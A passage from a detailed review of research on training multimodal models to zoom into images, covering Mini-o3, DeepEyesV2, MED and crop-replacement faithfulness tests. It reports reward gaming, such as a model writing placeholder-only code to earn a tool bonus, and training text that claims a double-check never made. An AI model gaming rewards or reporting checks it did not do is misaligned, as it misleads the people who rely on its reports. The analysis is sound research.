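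Their published example shows how closely the model follows what it was taught. The model is given a long infographic about the Marvel films and asked in which film Tony Stark creates an armour to save his life. Its first crop shows only the title. It writes that the relevant section isn't visible, crops elsewhere and reads the answer, "Iron Man". These steps match the template with one wrong box. Even the phrase "Now I will zoom in to look clearer at" comes from the prompt that Su and colleagues used to generate the training examples. Many people could answer this question without the infographic, and perhaps the model could too, so the example doesn't establish that the second crop was necessary.

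### Mini-o3 learns from six demonstrations

In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, aimed for much longer searches. They first tried reinforcement learning alone and got short responses with few turns. They then wrote six demonstrations by hand, prompted an existing multimodal model to imitate them on new questions, and kept about 6,000 of the resulting rollouts, all with correct final answers. In these rollouts, the model can crop the original image or any earlier crop, so it can abandon a region and go back.

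In one demonstration, the task is to find the number below the string "207784" in a photograph of a container yard. The first guess is that the string is a truck's licence plate, so the first crop is of the front of the truck. That crop shows no plate ("Wait. let me analyze"), and the next two are of the top right and then the top left of the photograph. Lai and colleagues call this trial and error. The crops then get smaller and smaller within the top left region, which is depth-first search, meaning that one region is followed down before another is tried. The text also keeps repeating the string, which they call goal maintenance. Near the end there is a remark about needing to double-check, followed by one more zoom and the answer "6".

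The instructions also tell the imitating model to "mimic human to think carefully", to include conjectures, and to explain how an old box was off when it chooses a new one. So the hesitation and self-correction in Mini-o3's rollouts came from both the demonstrations and the instructions. In another demonstration, about a partly hidden licence plate, the text includes "I double-checked" just before the answer, but there is no separate call for that check. A model that imitates such text can learn to report a check without making one, and a filter that considers only the final answer won't remove such text.

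For reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues built VisualProbe, which has 4,000 training questions and 500 test questions. They chose high-resolution images with small targets and many similar-looking distractors, so that one look would seldom be enough. Such questions suit GRPO, which can reinforce long searches only where they succeed more often than short ones. But Mini-o3 was therefore trained on the same kind of question it was tested on, which probably explains part of its lead over DeepEyes on the hard subset (48.0% to 35.1%).

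Mini-o3 also shrinks the images. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, a 12-million-pixel image takes up about 15,000 tokens, so two of them nearly fill the model's 32,000-token context. With a limit of 2 million pixels, an image takes at most about 2,600 tokens, which leaves room for many crops. With the 12-million-pixel limit, the model averaged one turn and scored 36.1% on the hard subset. With the 2-million-pixel limit, it scored 48.0% and averaged 5.6 turns in its correct rollouts. At half a million pixels it took more turns, 6.7, but scored only 36.4%. Some of Mini-o3's searching therefore seems to make up for a blurrier first view.

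### Over-turn masking

Training on long rollouts takes a lot of compute, so Lai and colleagues capped training rollouts at six turns. Early in training, more than 20% of rollouts reached the turn or context-length limit before giving an answer. Plain GRPO gives these a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer. The model can then increase its reward by guessing before it reaches a limit, since some guesses will be right.

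Over-turn masking removes this pressure. Suppose that of eight rollouts on a question, three finish with the right answer, two finish with a wrong one and three run out of turns. The training program proceeds as follows:

1. It assigns the usual rewards, 1 to the three right rollouts and 0 to the other five.
2. It calculates the advantages as usual. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48.
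3. It multiplies each advantage by a mask, which is 1 for a finished rollout and 0 for an unfinished one.
4. It averages the training objective over the five finished rollouts instead of all eight.

| Outcome | Number of rollouts | Reward | Advantage without masking | Advantage with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Wrong answer | 2 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Out of turns | 3 | 0 | −0.77 | 0 |

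The three unfinished rollouts no longer make long searches less likely, but they still have an indirect effect because their zeros count towards the mean in step 2. Leaving them out of that step as well would give the right rollouts only +0.82 and the wrong ones −1.22. As Lai and colleagues write the formula, unfinished rollouts therefore increase the credit for right answers and reduce the penalty for wrong ones.

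Masking lets the model keep searching whether or not it is making progress, but doesn't reward it for persisting. A rollout that was about to find the target on its seventh turn gets an advantage of zero, and so does one that cropped the same part of the image six times.

The following table compares Mini-o3 with versions that lack one part of the training. All four used a limit of 1 million pixels, which is why the full version scores below 48.0% on the hard subset:

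| Version | Hard (%) | Medium (%) | Easy (%) | Average turns in correct rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 44.4 | 47.9 | 67.4 | 5.5 |
| No hard training questions | 35.8 | 46.4 | 66.7 | 4.8 |
| No masking | 32.2 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 3.0 |
| No cold start | 25.4 | 18.7 | 57.3 | 1.0 |

The cold start matters most. Without it, the model averages one turn, and its accuracy on the hard subset is close to the untrained model's 23.9%. Masking adds 12.2 points on the hard subset but only 2.2 on the medium one. The hard subset has just 106 questions. Lai and colleagues average over many attempts at each question, which reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers but not from the choice of questions.

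### From six turns to thirty-two

The best-known result of Mini-o3 is that a model trained with at most six turns can use many more when tested. Lai and colleagues raised the test limit from 4 turns to 32, and accuracy on the hard subset kept rising. The published curve has no labels on its individual points, but they do give the number of turns in correct rollouts:

| Turns | Without masking (% of correct rollouts) | With masking (% of correct rollouts) |
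|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| 4–7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| 8–15 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 16–23 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 24–31 | 0 | 0.1 |

Masking clearly lengthens the searches that succeed, but searches of "tens of turns" account for very little of the accuracy. More than half of the correct rollouts still take fewer than four turns, and only 2% take 16 or more. If the overall score of 48.0% comes from the highest limit, rollouts with eight or more turns contribute about 6.8 percentage points of it, and those with 16 or more contribute about one.

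The rising curve is also weaker evidence that looking again helps than it seems. If a rollout that reaches the limit counts as wrong, as it does in training, raising the limit helps any model that is slow to answer. A model that could have answered correctly after its first crop but made nine more unnecessary ones would score 0 with a limit of eight turns and 1 with a limit of sixteen. A fairer test would make the model answer at each limit and compare those answers with the ones it gives after further crops.

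Mini-o3 was trained on some searches longer than six turns before reinforcement learning, so its ability to go beyond six turns is not entirely its own extrapolation. *HaPRL* (2026), a later visual search system that reuses Mini-o3's cold-start data, counts 7,267 rollouts in it, of which 510 (about 7%) have more than six turns. The six-turn limit therefore applied to reinforcement learning but not to the cold-start data.

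Lai and colleagues aren't quite consistent about whether the low turn limit in training reduces accuracy. In their introduction, they say that cutting the limit from 16 turns to 6 shortened training from ten days to about three and hardly affected accuracy. In a separate comparison, the model trained with a limit of 12 turns learned more slowly than the one with a limit of 6 but eventually reached higher accuracy.

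### DeepEyesV2 and reinforcement learning alone

*DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, November 2025), from the group behind DeepEyes, reported that reinforcement learning alone did not teach the group's next model to use tools reliably. It repeated the DeepEyes approach with a more general tool, in which the model writes Python code to process images or do calculations. At first the model occasionally wrote code, much of which failed to run. It then stopped writing code and answered directly.

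Adding the DeepEyes tool bonus led the model to write working code for a while. Eventually, it wrote exactly one block of code per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.

Both this model and DeepEyes settled on roughly one call per question, which is all the bonus rewards, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. They differ in what a minimal call returns. In DeepEyes, any valid box returns an enlarged piece of the picture, which may help even if the model chose it carelessly, while a code block containing only comments returns nothing. DeepEyes could also build on the model's existing ability to locate objects, whereas a model is much less likely to stumble upon code that both runs and helps with the question.

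Pixel Reasoner is harder to reconcile with DeepEyes, because its model also cropped by giving four numbers, yet it stopped cropping when trained without a cold start. Several differences could explain this. Pixel Reasoner's training mixed photographs with videos, whose operations caused errors, and many of its questions didn't need a crop, whereas DeepEyes used questions selected to favour cropping. Pixel Reasoner's curiosity bonus is also small and disappears above 30%, while DeepEyes keeps earning its bonus however often it zooms. No one has varied these factors separately. Together, the results suggest that reinforcement learning without examples can sustain one simple call if that call is rewarded, but nothing in them suggests that it can produce long searches in models of this size.

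Hong and colleagues therefore added a cold start, using rollouts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and dropped the tool bonus. During reinforcement learning, the model then used tools less often but didn't stop, and the number of calls still varied between questions. In one published rollout, it opens a webpage by writing code, which no cold-start example had shown. This is a better candidate for an emergent behaviour than anything in Pixel Reasoner or Mini-o3, though it is a single example. More reliable tool use didn't bring higher accuracy on V*, where Hong and colleagues report 81.8% for DeepEyesV2 and 85.6% for DeepEyes.

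### Mini-o3's examples made a newer model worse

If Mini-o3's cold start teaches good searching, its examples should help other models too. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PixelEyes*, tested this in July 2026 with Qwen3-VL-4B. They fine-tuned one copy on Mini-o3's rollouts and another on 5,800 rollouts of their own, which Gemini 3 Flash had produced for questions from the same source. The percentages of correct answers were:

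| Qwen3-VL-4B | VisualProbe hard | VisualProbe medium | VisualProbe easy | Pinpoint-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 34.91 | 40.30 | 56.74 | 46.19 |
| Fine-tuned on Mini-o3's rollouts | 24.52 | 33.58 | 38.29 | 29.56 |
| Fine-tuned on PixelEyes's rollouts | 50.94 | 52.24 | 68.09 | 52.66 |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 54.72 | 55.22 | 68.79 | 54.73 |

Mini-o3's rollouts lowered accuracy on every set. The model had learned to keep searching, but it often repeatedly cropped the same region, or smaller parts of it, until it ran out of turns.

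The copy trained on Mini-o3's rollouts got no reinforcement learning afterwards, so this doesn't test Mini-o3's full method. Gong and colleagues also allowed only six turns in testing, so a search that would have escaped its loop later counted as a failure. And fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can do harm by itself, as Chen and colleagues found with mathematics problems. But Mini-o3's reinforcement learning might not cure the loops either, because over-turn masking removes the penalty for rollouts that loop until the turns run out. Gong and colleagues left masking out of their own training.

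*HaPRL* supports the finding. It reports removing 700 of Mini-o3's rollouts that consisted largely of recovery phrases or repeated long sentences, because both patterns persisted after supervised training and reappeared as loops. It also reports that a model could imitate the examples more accurately, as measured by training loss, and still produce more repeated crops.

Gong and colleagues blame depth-first search, and their system checks separate regions of the image before going deeper into any of them. Their own comparison gives this explanation little support. With ordinary rectangular crops, the model scored about 49% on Pinpoint-Bench whether its examples showed depth-first search, region-by-region search or no fixed order. The order mattered only when they also added SAMTok, a separate model that outlines the object described in a call and so produces a tighter crop. The particular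 rollouts in Mini-o3's data, with their repetitions and talk of recovery, are therefore a more likely cause than depth-first search in general.

Pinpoint-Bench, which Gong and colleagues also created, has 433 questions about objects that take up 0.07% of the picture on average, or roughly 116 by 116 pixels in an image of 5,500 by 3,516. Each target comes with an outline, so a program can check whether any crop touched it. Mini-o3's crops touched the target on 78.5% of the questions, but it answered only 44.3% correctly. On 38.3% of the questions, it reached the target and still answered wrongly. The measure is lenient, since an overlap of one pixel counts and a very large crop will often include the target by accident. Even so, finding the right place was evidently not Mini-o3's main problem.

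DeepEyes had nearly the opposite result. Its crops touched the target on only 20.8% of the questions, yet it answered 39.7% correctly. Of its 172 right answers on this benchmark, 128 (about three quarters) came without any crop that touched the target. Unless the evaluation misread its coordinates, DeepEyes reached those answers without an enlarged view of the target.

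## How much of the accuracy gain comes from zooming?

The Pinpoint-Bench results and Zheng and colleagues' comparison of DeepEyes with a text-only variant both come from finished models. To find out what training improves, researchers have to test the same model repeatedly as it trains, with and without the zoom tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (February 2026, accepted at the machine learning conference ICML) does this with a method called MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose).

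### Testing each checkpoint twice

The MED study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with a zoom tool, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had. The training used about 15,000 questions, roughly 80% of them from the training sets of Mini-o3 and Thyme, a model that crops images by writing code. The models were rewarded only for correct final answers. The researchers froze the vision encoder, so any improvement in reading the images had to come from the language model using its image tokens better.

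They saved each model 20 times during training. Counting the untrained model, that makes 21 checkpoints, and each took two tests on V\*, both versions of HR-Bench and the three subsets of VisualProbe. In one test, the prompt described the zoom tool and the model could call it. In the other, there was no tool and no description of one. The difference between the two scores is the tool gap:

tool gap = accuracy with the tool − tool-free accuracy

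Because accuracy with the tool is tool-free accuracy plus the tool gap, the change since the start of training splits the same way:

change in accuracy with the tool = change in tool-free accuracy + change in the tool gap

MED calls the last term the tool-induced change. Averaged over the six benchmarks, the results in percent were:

| | Qwen2.5-VL: before | After | Change | Qwen3-VL: before | After | Change |
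|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free | 48.4 | 63.4 | +15.0 | 53.0 | 69.3 | +16.3 |
| With the tool | 41.9 | 65.4 | +23.4 | 61.2 | 74.2 | +13.0 |
| Tool gap | −6.4 | +2.0 | +8.4 | +8.2 | +4.9 | −3.3 |

After training, both models were much more accurate when answering without the tool. For Qwen2.5-VL, the tool-induced change added 8.4 points, but 6.4 of those only made up for the tool having lowered the model's accuracy before training. For Qwen3-VL, the tool-induced change was negative because the tool still helped after training, but by less than before.

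### What the tool's share measures

MED summarises all this in one number, the tool's share of total change. At each checkpoint, it takes the size of the tool-free change and the size of the tool-induced change, ignoring whether they are positive or negative. It then adds up each kind over the whole of training:

tool's share = total tool-induced change ÷ (total tool-free change + total tool-induced change)

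The share of the gain from zooming was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.20–0.41 and 0.10–0.31. The paper concludes that the tool-free part accounts for over 70% of "learning progress".

That description is loose because the published figure isn't a share of the accuracy gain. Qwen3-VL's 0.22 mostly measures the gap between its accuracy with and without the tool, which was shrinking. Its accuracy rose by 16.3 points without the tool and by only 13.0 with it, so the tool-induced change contributed −3.3 points to the improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL, comparing only the first and last checkpoints attributes 8.4 of the 23.4 points gained to the tool-induced change, or 36%, a little more than the published share.

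The share also doesn't measure how useful the tool was before training. If a tool added 8 points before training and 8 points at every later checkpoint, its share would be zero. Qwen3-VL is close to this case. Before this training, the tool raised its score on V\* from 82.7% to 90.1% and on the medium part of VisualProbe from 23.5% to 37.7%. A low share is therefore evidence about what this round of reinforcement learning taught, and it understates the value of a tool the model could already use well.

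### Four ways a tool can change an answer

A tool gap of 5 points could mean that the tool fixed five answers and spoiled none, or that it fixed thirty and spoiled twenty-five. MED separates these cases by following individual questions. Accuracy with the tool consists of the tool-free failures that the tool test gets right, plus the tool-free successes that it doesn't lose. Subtracting tool-free accuracy leaves the fixed answers minus the lost ones. Each group then divides according to whether the model made a call:

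tool gap = call gain + schema gain − call harm − schema harm

The schema is the tool's description in the prompt. Schema gain and schema harm cover answers that change when the tool is available but the model doesn't call it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right without the tool. With the tool, the following answers change:

| | After a call | Without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right with the tool | 9 (call gain) | 1 (schema gain) |
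| Right before, wrong with the tool | 4 (call harm) | 1 (schema harm) |

The tool fixes ten answers and loses five, so the gap is 5 points and accuracy with the tool is 65%.

MED then breaks each term into three factors. Call gain is the share of questions that the model fails without the tool, times how often it calls the tool on those questions, times how often such a call ends in a right answer. If the model above calls the tool on 30 of its 40 failures and gets 9 of those 30 right, its call gain is 0.40 × 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.09, or 9 points. If training then raises its tool-free accuracy to 75% and leaves the other two factors unchanged, call gain falls to 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.30, or about 5.6 points, because there are fewer failures left to fix. Call gain can therefore fall without the model getting worse at zooming.

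The four terms divide up the accuracy change but don't establish what caused it. An answer that becomes right after a call may be due to the crop, the text the model wrote in making the call, or the different prompt. The prompt alone can have a large effect. When the researchers described the tool to the untrained models but blocked its use, average accuracy fell by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. They were right to leave the description out of the tool-free test, because with the blocked condition as the baseline, the tool would have seemed to add 21.2 points to Qwen3-VL's accuracy before training instead of 8.2.

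### Less harm, but hardly more correction

Training made calls much safer. The rates below, in percent, cover only questions on which the model made a call:

| | Qwen2.5-VL: before | After | Qwen3-VL: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-free failures that became right | 9.7 | 13.2 | 41.1 | 36.6 |
| Tool-free successes that became wrong | 39.8 | 4.4 | 15.7 | 6.8 |

At the start of training, when Qwen2.5-VL called the tool, it got wrong about four in ten of the questions it would have answered correctly without it. By the end, that share was below one in twenty. Among questions it would have got wrong without the tool, the share that tool calls fixed barely changed. For Qwen3-VL that share fell slightly, though neither change is clearly larger than the sampling error. The paper concludes that the models learned to limit the harm from calling the tool but did not master it.

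Some of the fall in harm may have little to do with the tool. As a model gets better at a type of question, its right answers presumably depend less on the exact prompt, so fewer of them would flip in either test.

The flat correction rate could be misleading, because the remaining failures get harder as training goes on. The researchers therefore rechecked the questions each model had failed at the start of training. After training, tool calls on those questions led to right answers much more often, but the model could by then answer many of them without the tool. On the ones it still couldn't, the correction rate showed little improvement. This is fairly good evidence that zooming didn't extend to new, harder questions. It is weaker evidence that the model's zooming didn't improve, because under MED, the tool gets no credit for any question the model can also answer without it.

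To see what went wrong on the hard questions, two of the researchers examined Qwen2.5-VL's persistent failures on V\*, HR-Bench 4K and the hard part of VisualProbe. These are questions the model failed without the tool both before and after training, and 370 of them also came out wrong with the tool available. The model had made no call in 271 cases and at least one call in 99. (Some of the 370 are probably the same HR-Bench question with its options reordered.) The researchers labelled all 99 cases with calls and a random 100 of those without:

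| What happened | Cases | Estimated share of all 370 |
|---|---|---|
| No call, though the model should have made one | 82 of 100 | 60% |
| No call, and not clearly a missed one | 18 of 100 | 13% |
| Wrong crop | 52 of 99 | 14% |
| Right crop, wrong answer | 37 of 99 | 10% |
| Right crop, but the target was still hard to make out | 10 of 99 | 3% |

The last column scales the sample up to all 370 cases. By this estimate, the most common failure was not zooming at all. But the labellers knew that the model had answered wrongly, which makes it easy to decide that it should have zoomed. Zooming wouldn't necessarily have helped, since in the cases where the model did zoom, over half of the calls zoomed in on the wrong place.

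The researchers also examined all 269 questions that the finished models got wrong without the tool but right after calling it. Human annotators and Google's Gemini 3 Pro separately judged whether the crop had helped. Both judged that it had in 52 of Qwen2.5-VL's 82 cases (63.4%) and 174 of Qwen3-VL's 187 (93.0%). So when zooming is followed by a corrected answer, people can usually see how the crop could have helped, especially with a model that could already use the tool. But the judges could see the model's reasoning and the right answer, and a sensible crop followed by a right answer doesn't prove that the crop led to it.

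Adding a 0.1-point tool bonus made little difference to this pattern. With the bonus, Qwen2.5-VL called the tool more often both on questions it would otherwise have failed and on questions it would have got right, so call gain and call harm both rose. Qwen3-VL behaved much the same with or without the bonus.

### Training without the tool

Training with zooming could still improve accuracy without the tool, because a model that has seen thousands of crops might learn from them what to look for in the whole picture. To test this, the MED researchers repeated the training without the tool. Qwen2.5-VL finished at 64.4% when trained without the tool and 63.6% when trained with it, while Qwen3-VL finished at 67.8% and 68.1%. (These figures differ slightly from those in the first table because the paper's own figures differ.) Over all 21 checkpoints, the two kinds of training differed by less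 than two points on average. Training on the questions without crops was therefore enough to produce the tool-free gain.

This control also allows a more practical comparison, between a model that never had the tool and one that had it in both training and testing. With the tool, Qwen2.5-VL, which had to learn to use it, scored only one point higher (65.4% against 64.4%). Qwen3-VL, which could already use the tool before this training, scored about six points higher (74.2% against 67.8%).

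Other experiments suggest that crops seen in training can have a lasting effect on a model. *Diversity Over Frequency* (Kim, Tan and Kim, 2026) continued training Mini-o3 on questions about three-dimensional space, such as which way a person is facing. With a plain outcome reward, the share of rollouts with a tool call fell from about 20% to 2%, while accuracy rose to 59.2%. A version that could never call the tool reached 58.1%, which is close to MED's result.

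Kim and colleagues added entropy regularization, a term in the training objective that keeps the model's outputs varied. With the tool available, accuracy rose to 62.9%, even though the model zoomed in only about 3% of rollouts by the end of training. With the tool banned, the same term gave only 57.8%. A DeepEyes-style bonus raised the share of rollouts with a tool call to 100%, but accuracy reached only 59.9%. Partway through training, the model with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one with the plain reward, but its crops overlapped one another just as much. The model with entropy regularization spread its crops more widely.

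Kim and colleagues describe the early calls as scaffolding that supports learning and is then no longer needed. A five-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of questions, since the benchmark has 5,250 of them. Differences between training runs could account for some of it, and banning the tool may disrupt a model that had already learned to rely on it. If the result holds, MED's split understates the tool's contribution in cases like this, because accuracy gained from zooming during training would count as tool-free.

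Cui, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-to-Self*, ran a closer copy of MED's control, with four runs for each kind of training and a wider set of tools. The tool-trained model learned faster and peaked at 0.76, compared with 0.72 for the model without tools. It then declined while the other kept improving. The tool gap peaked early, at 6.4 points, and shrank to 3.6. Which kind of training looks better therefore depends partly on when training stops.

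### Released models with the tool switched off

The same comparison can be made with models that other groups have already trained, but only at the end of training. Zhao and colleagues found that the tool raised Pixel Reasoner's accuracy by 2.6 points on V\* and lowered it by 1.1 on HR-Bench 8K. It raised DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.4 points on HR-Bench 8K and slightly lowered it on V\*. Wei, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zooming without Zooming*, found instead that the tool raised DeepEyes's accuracy on V\* from 81.2% to 85.6%. Averaged over the four benchmarks they tested, the tool added 2.0 points for DeepEyes and 0.6 for Thyme.

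Even with average gains this small, there could be many questions that the models can solve only with tools. Guo, Yu and colleagues (*With Tools or Because of Tools?*, 2026) checked this for DeepEyesV2 and Thyme on tasks that included charts, text recognition and mathematics. They compared each model with itself when told not to use tools, and with a separate model trained without tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of these two alternatives. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. These percentages somewhat favor the no-tool side because it gets two attempts at each problem.

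Their count of changed answers is closer to MED's accounting. On questions where DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% of its answers were corrections and 9.4% were new errors, compared with the same model without tools. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. Tool use thus changed nearly a fifth of DeepEyesV2's answers on these questions but left its overall accuracy almost unchanged.

### Zooming without Zooming

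If most of the gain comes from practice, developers might do better to design the practice around small details and skip the zooming. Wei and colleagues did this in February 2026. They use crops to make the training questions, but the model they train only ever answers from the whole picture:

1. A detector proposes boxes around objects, and a program keeps the small ones, for instance those that cover less than a tenth of the image.
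2. A large teacher model sees only the enlarged crop and writes questions about it.
3. Teacher models answer each question several times from the crop. The question stays only if they largely agree.
4. The program attaches the question to the full image, draws the box on it and adds a phrase tying the question to the box.
5. After a smaller model has filtered out the easy questions, the student model trains on the remaining 74,000 by reinforcement learning.

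At test time there is no box and no crop. The trained models are called ZwZ, and the 8-billion-parameter version starts from Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy, in percent, compares with that of its starting model as follows (MME-RealWorld is a broader test of perception):

| Model | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K | MME-RealWorld | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, one look | 86.4 | 78.9 | 74.6 | 66.0 | 76.5 |
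| Qwen3-VL-8B with a zoom tool | 90.1 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 66.0 | 79.1 |
| ZwZ-8B, one look | 91.1 | 84.4 | 82.0 | 69.9 | 81.9 |

ZwZ-8B was more accurate than its starting model was with a zoom tool, and about ten times as fast as models that zoom. Wei and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the benefit of zooming has moved into the model's weights.

The comparison is uneven, however, because only ZwZ-8B had extra training. The same starting model, trained without a tool on DeepEyes's 47,000 questions, also beat the model with a tool but no extra training on both versions of HR-Bench (84.8% and 80.1%). Those questions were not made from crops as ZwZ-8B's were, so ordinary training explains part of the improvement.

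A smaller experiment with 10,000 questions better separates the effects of each change to the training data. When the teachers wrote questions from the full image, the student averaged 66.9% over six benchmarks. Writing questions from crops raised this to 68.0%, and drawing the box on the training images raised it to 70.9%. So most of the improvement came from showing the student where to look during training, and it remained when the test images had no boxes. The averages include ZoomBench, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues built with nearly the same procedure as the training data. Without it, the total gain falls from about 4.0 points to 2.3.

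ZoomBench includes the right crop for every question, so it can measure how much a perfect zoom would add. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.9% of questions correctly from the full picture and 63.1% from the crop, a "zooming gap" of 25.2 points. ZwZ-8B scored 58.1% and 73.4%, which still leaves a gap of 15.3 points. Because accuracy on the crops also rose by 10 points, about half of the 20-point improvement on full pictures may reflect better recognition, which the model could have learned from its larger teachers. The other half is consistent with the model having become better at finding the relevant detail.

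The training may also make the model worse at other tasks. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the 7-billion-parameter ZwZ model scored 88.0% on V\*, close to the published 88.5%, but only 71.4% on questions about charts, where its starting model scored 84.5%. A successor method, *Vision-OPD* (2026), doesn't use the large teachers. It trains the model to match its predictions from the whole image to those it makes from the crop.

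### What a single look cannot replace

Wei and colleagues trained on full-resolution images, and they note that their argument applies when a crop only makes existing detail easier to see. If a system shrinks the image first, the answer may depend on detail that only a crop from the original can restore.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, tested how often zooming helps by supplying new pixels and how often enlarging the existing ones is enough. They took questions that three open models got wrong from the whole picture but right with an ideal crop, and replaced the crop with an enlargement of the same region made from pixels the model had already received. Even when the first view had only 1/17 of the original's pixels, this fixed 47–73% of the failures, while enlarging a random region fixed 1–3%. New pixels were necessary for 23–50% of the failures at that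 resolution, and for 12–23% when the first view had a quarter of the original's pixels.

The detail usually survives in the shrunken picture, but whether it survives in the image tokens is less certain. When Ge and colleagues gave the models the existing tokens for the right region again, without re-encoding it, the models corrected only 4–19% of their failures. Enlarging the region spreads the same pixels over more tokens. An ideal zoom added 11–15 points on V\* for the two Qwen models even at full resolution, where it supplied no new pixels.

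Cui and colleagues looked for the same limit in training. They split the questions that a tool could fix by whether it still fixed them when given only the shrunken image. Where it did, the tool-trained model, answering without the tool, got right up to 19% of the questions that the model trained without tools got wrong. Where the tool needed the original pixels, the figure stayed at about 2%. Some of the 19% is probably ordinary disagreement between two separately trained models. The 2% is a poor estimate of how much, because neither model can be expected to answer questions whose evidence it never received. When they raised the resolution of the whole image for the questions that had needed the original pixels, the tool-trained model learned to answer nearly as many of them without the tool.

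## What happens when the zoomed image is replaced?

Switching off the zoom tool removes the call, the text around it and the crop. Replacing only the crop is closer to the working test for a genuine look, because the call and the text stay the same and only the image changes.

### Corrupting the crop and the text separately

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, ran an early version of this test on DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. They took rollouts that contained a crop, changed one part and had the model give its final answer again. In one condition, they replaced the crop with another region of the picture and kept the text. In the other, they kept the crop and had GPT-4o insert a mistake into the text. Accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

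| Benchmark | DeepEyes: wrong crop | DeepEyes: mistake in text | Pixel Reasoner: wrong crop | Pixel Reasoner: mistake in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | −1.05 | −13.09 | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| HR-Bench 4K | −0.75 | −13.25 | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| HR-Bench 8K | +0.12 | −9.00 | −0.55 | −3.16 |

Wrong crops made almost no difference to DeepEyes's performance on V\*. The reported p-value implies that only six of its 191 answers changed in correctness, with four becoming wrong and two becoming right. Replacing the crop with random noise, or masking the target inside it, also had very small effects. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore what they zoom in on and rely on their text.

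The comparison between crops and text is uneven, though. GPT-4o was told to make the text support a wrong option, whereas a misplaced crop usually just lacks evidence. If the altered text calls a white helmet red, a fair comparison would use a crop that shows a red helmet.

The text also stayed fixed when the crop changed, so it presumably still included what the model had written after seeing the real crop. If the model had already written that the helmet was white, it had little need to use the crop again. The experiment shows that these models can answer from text they have already written, but the real crop may have influenced that text.

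### Replacing every crop as the model works

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (August 2026), Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing each crop while the rollout is still in progress. Everything the model writes afterwards is then a response to the wrong crop. They describe a rollout with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show what can influence what. The picture and the question can affect the answer by three routes:

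- **Directly.** The model could have answered from its first view.
- **Through the crop.** The model makes a call, the call determines the crop, and what the crop shows affects the answer.
- **Through the call alone.** Writing the call affects the answer whatever the crop shows.

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of the zoom call alone on the model's answer as a shortcut, because choosing where to zoom could determine the answer even if the crop came back blank.

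They tested six models on V\*, both versions of HR-Bench, VisualProbe and a smaller version of MME-RealWorld. Each replacement crop had the same shape as the real one but came from a random place in the same picture. A model could make up to 12 calls. The results on V\* were:

| Model | Tool-free accuracy (%) | With real crops (%) | With random crops (%) | Change from real to random (points) | Calls per question, real → random | Reached the call limit with random crops |
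|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | +0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | −1.0 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | −2.1 | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | −48.2 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | −60.7 | 1.1 → 6.5 | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | −64.2 | 2.1 → 9.1 | 84.8% |

For DeepEyes, the change of +0.5 points corresponds to a single question. The result was similar on VisualProbe, where zooming should matter more. DeepEyes scored 42.9% both with real crops and without the tool, and 44.2% with random crops. A model that never used its crops would produce these results, as would one that detected useless crops and relied on its first view instead. But DeepEyes did no better with real crops than without the tool, so these two results show no sign that the crops helped.

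Thyme's result was similar, a change of −1.0 points, but it can't show whether Thyme uses the crops it requests. Thyme made only about one call for every ten questions, so most questions had no crop to replace.

When its zoomed crops were replaced, Pixel Reasoner lost only 2.1 points on V\*, but its accuracy on the MME-RealWorld questions fell from 64.4% to 49.3%, below the 54.4% it scored without tools. That set has 1,919 questions, so chance can't explain the fall. One benchmark is therefore not enough to test whether a model relies on its crops, since this apparently depends on the kind of question.

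### Lost evidence or an endless search?

Mini-o3 and the two Qwen3-VL models often flagged that a random crop didn't show what they had requested, and tried again. In one published rollout, Mini-o3 is asked what a glove is made of. It receives an irrelevant crop, writes that it seems to have missed the glove, and requests a different region. Every later crop in this test is also wrong, so the model can keep searching until it runs out of calls.

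With random crops, 84.8% of Mini-o3's rollouts reached the call limit, and a rollout that ended without an answer counted as wrong. Missing answers could therefore account for much of the 64.2-point fall. To check this, Wang and colleagues repeated the test but told the model, when it reached the limit, that it had no calls left and had to answer.

| Model | Random crops (%) | Random crops, forced answer (%) | Real crops (%) | Remaining fall (points) |
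|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 38.2 | 69.6 | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.4 | 73.0 | 91.1 | 18.1 |
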